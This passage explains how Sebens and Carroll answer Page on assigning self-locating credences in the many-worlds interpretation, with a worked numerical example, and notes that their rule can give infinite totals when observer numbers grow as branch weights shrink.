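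Sebens and Carroll reply that their principle supplies the missing rule. An observer should work out a credence for being each copy, multiply it by the Born-rule probability of "up" for that copy's particle, and add the results. If two equally likely copies have particles with weights of 0.9 and 0.3 for "up", each copy should have a credence of 0.6 in "up". This gives definite numbers where Page found several possibilities, but only by adding a principle about rational belief, which supports Page's claim that the Born rule isn't enough by itself.

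They also acknowledge a limit to the rule. It counts observers from all times, so the total can become infinite if the number of observers on a branch grows at least as fast as the branch's weight falls. For example, if the number doubles every day and the weight halves, each day adds the same amount to the total. If this continued forever, the rule would give no definite credences.
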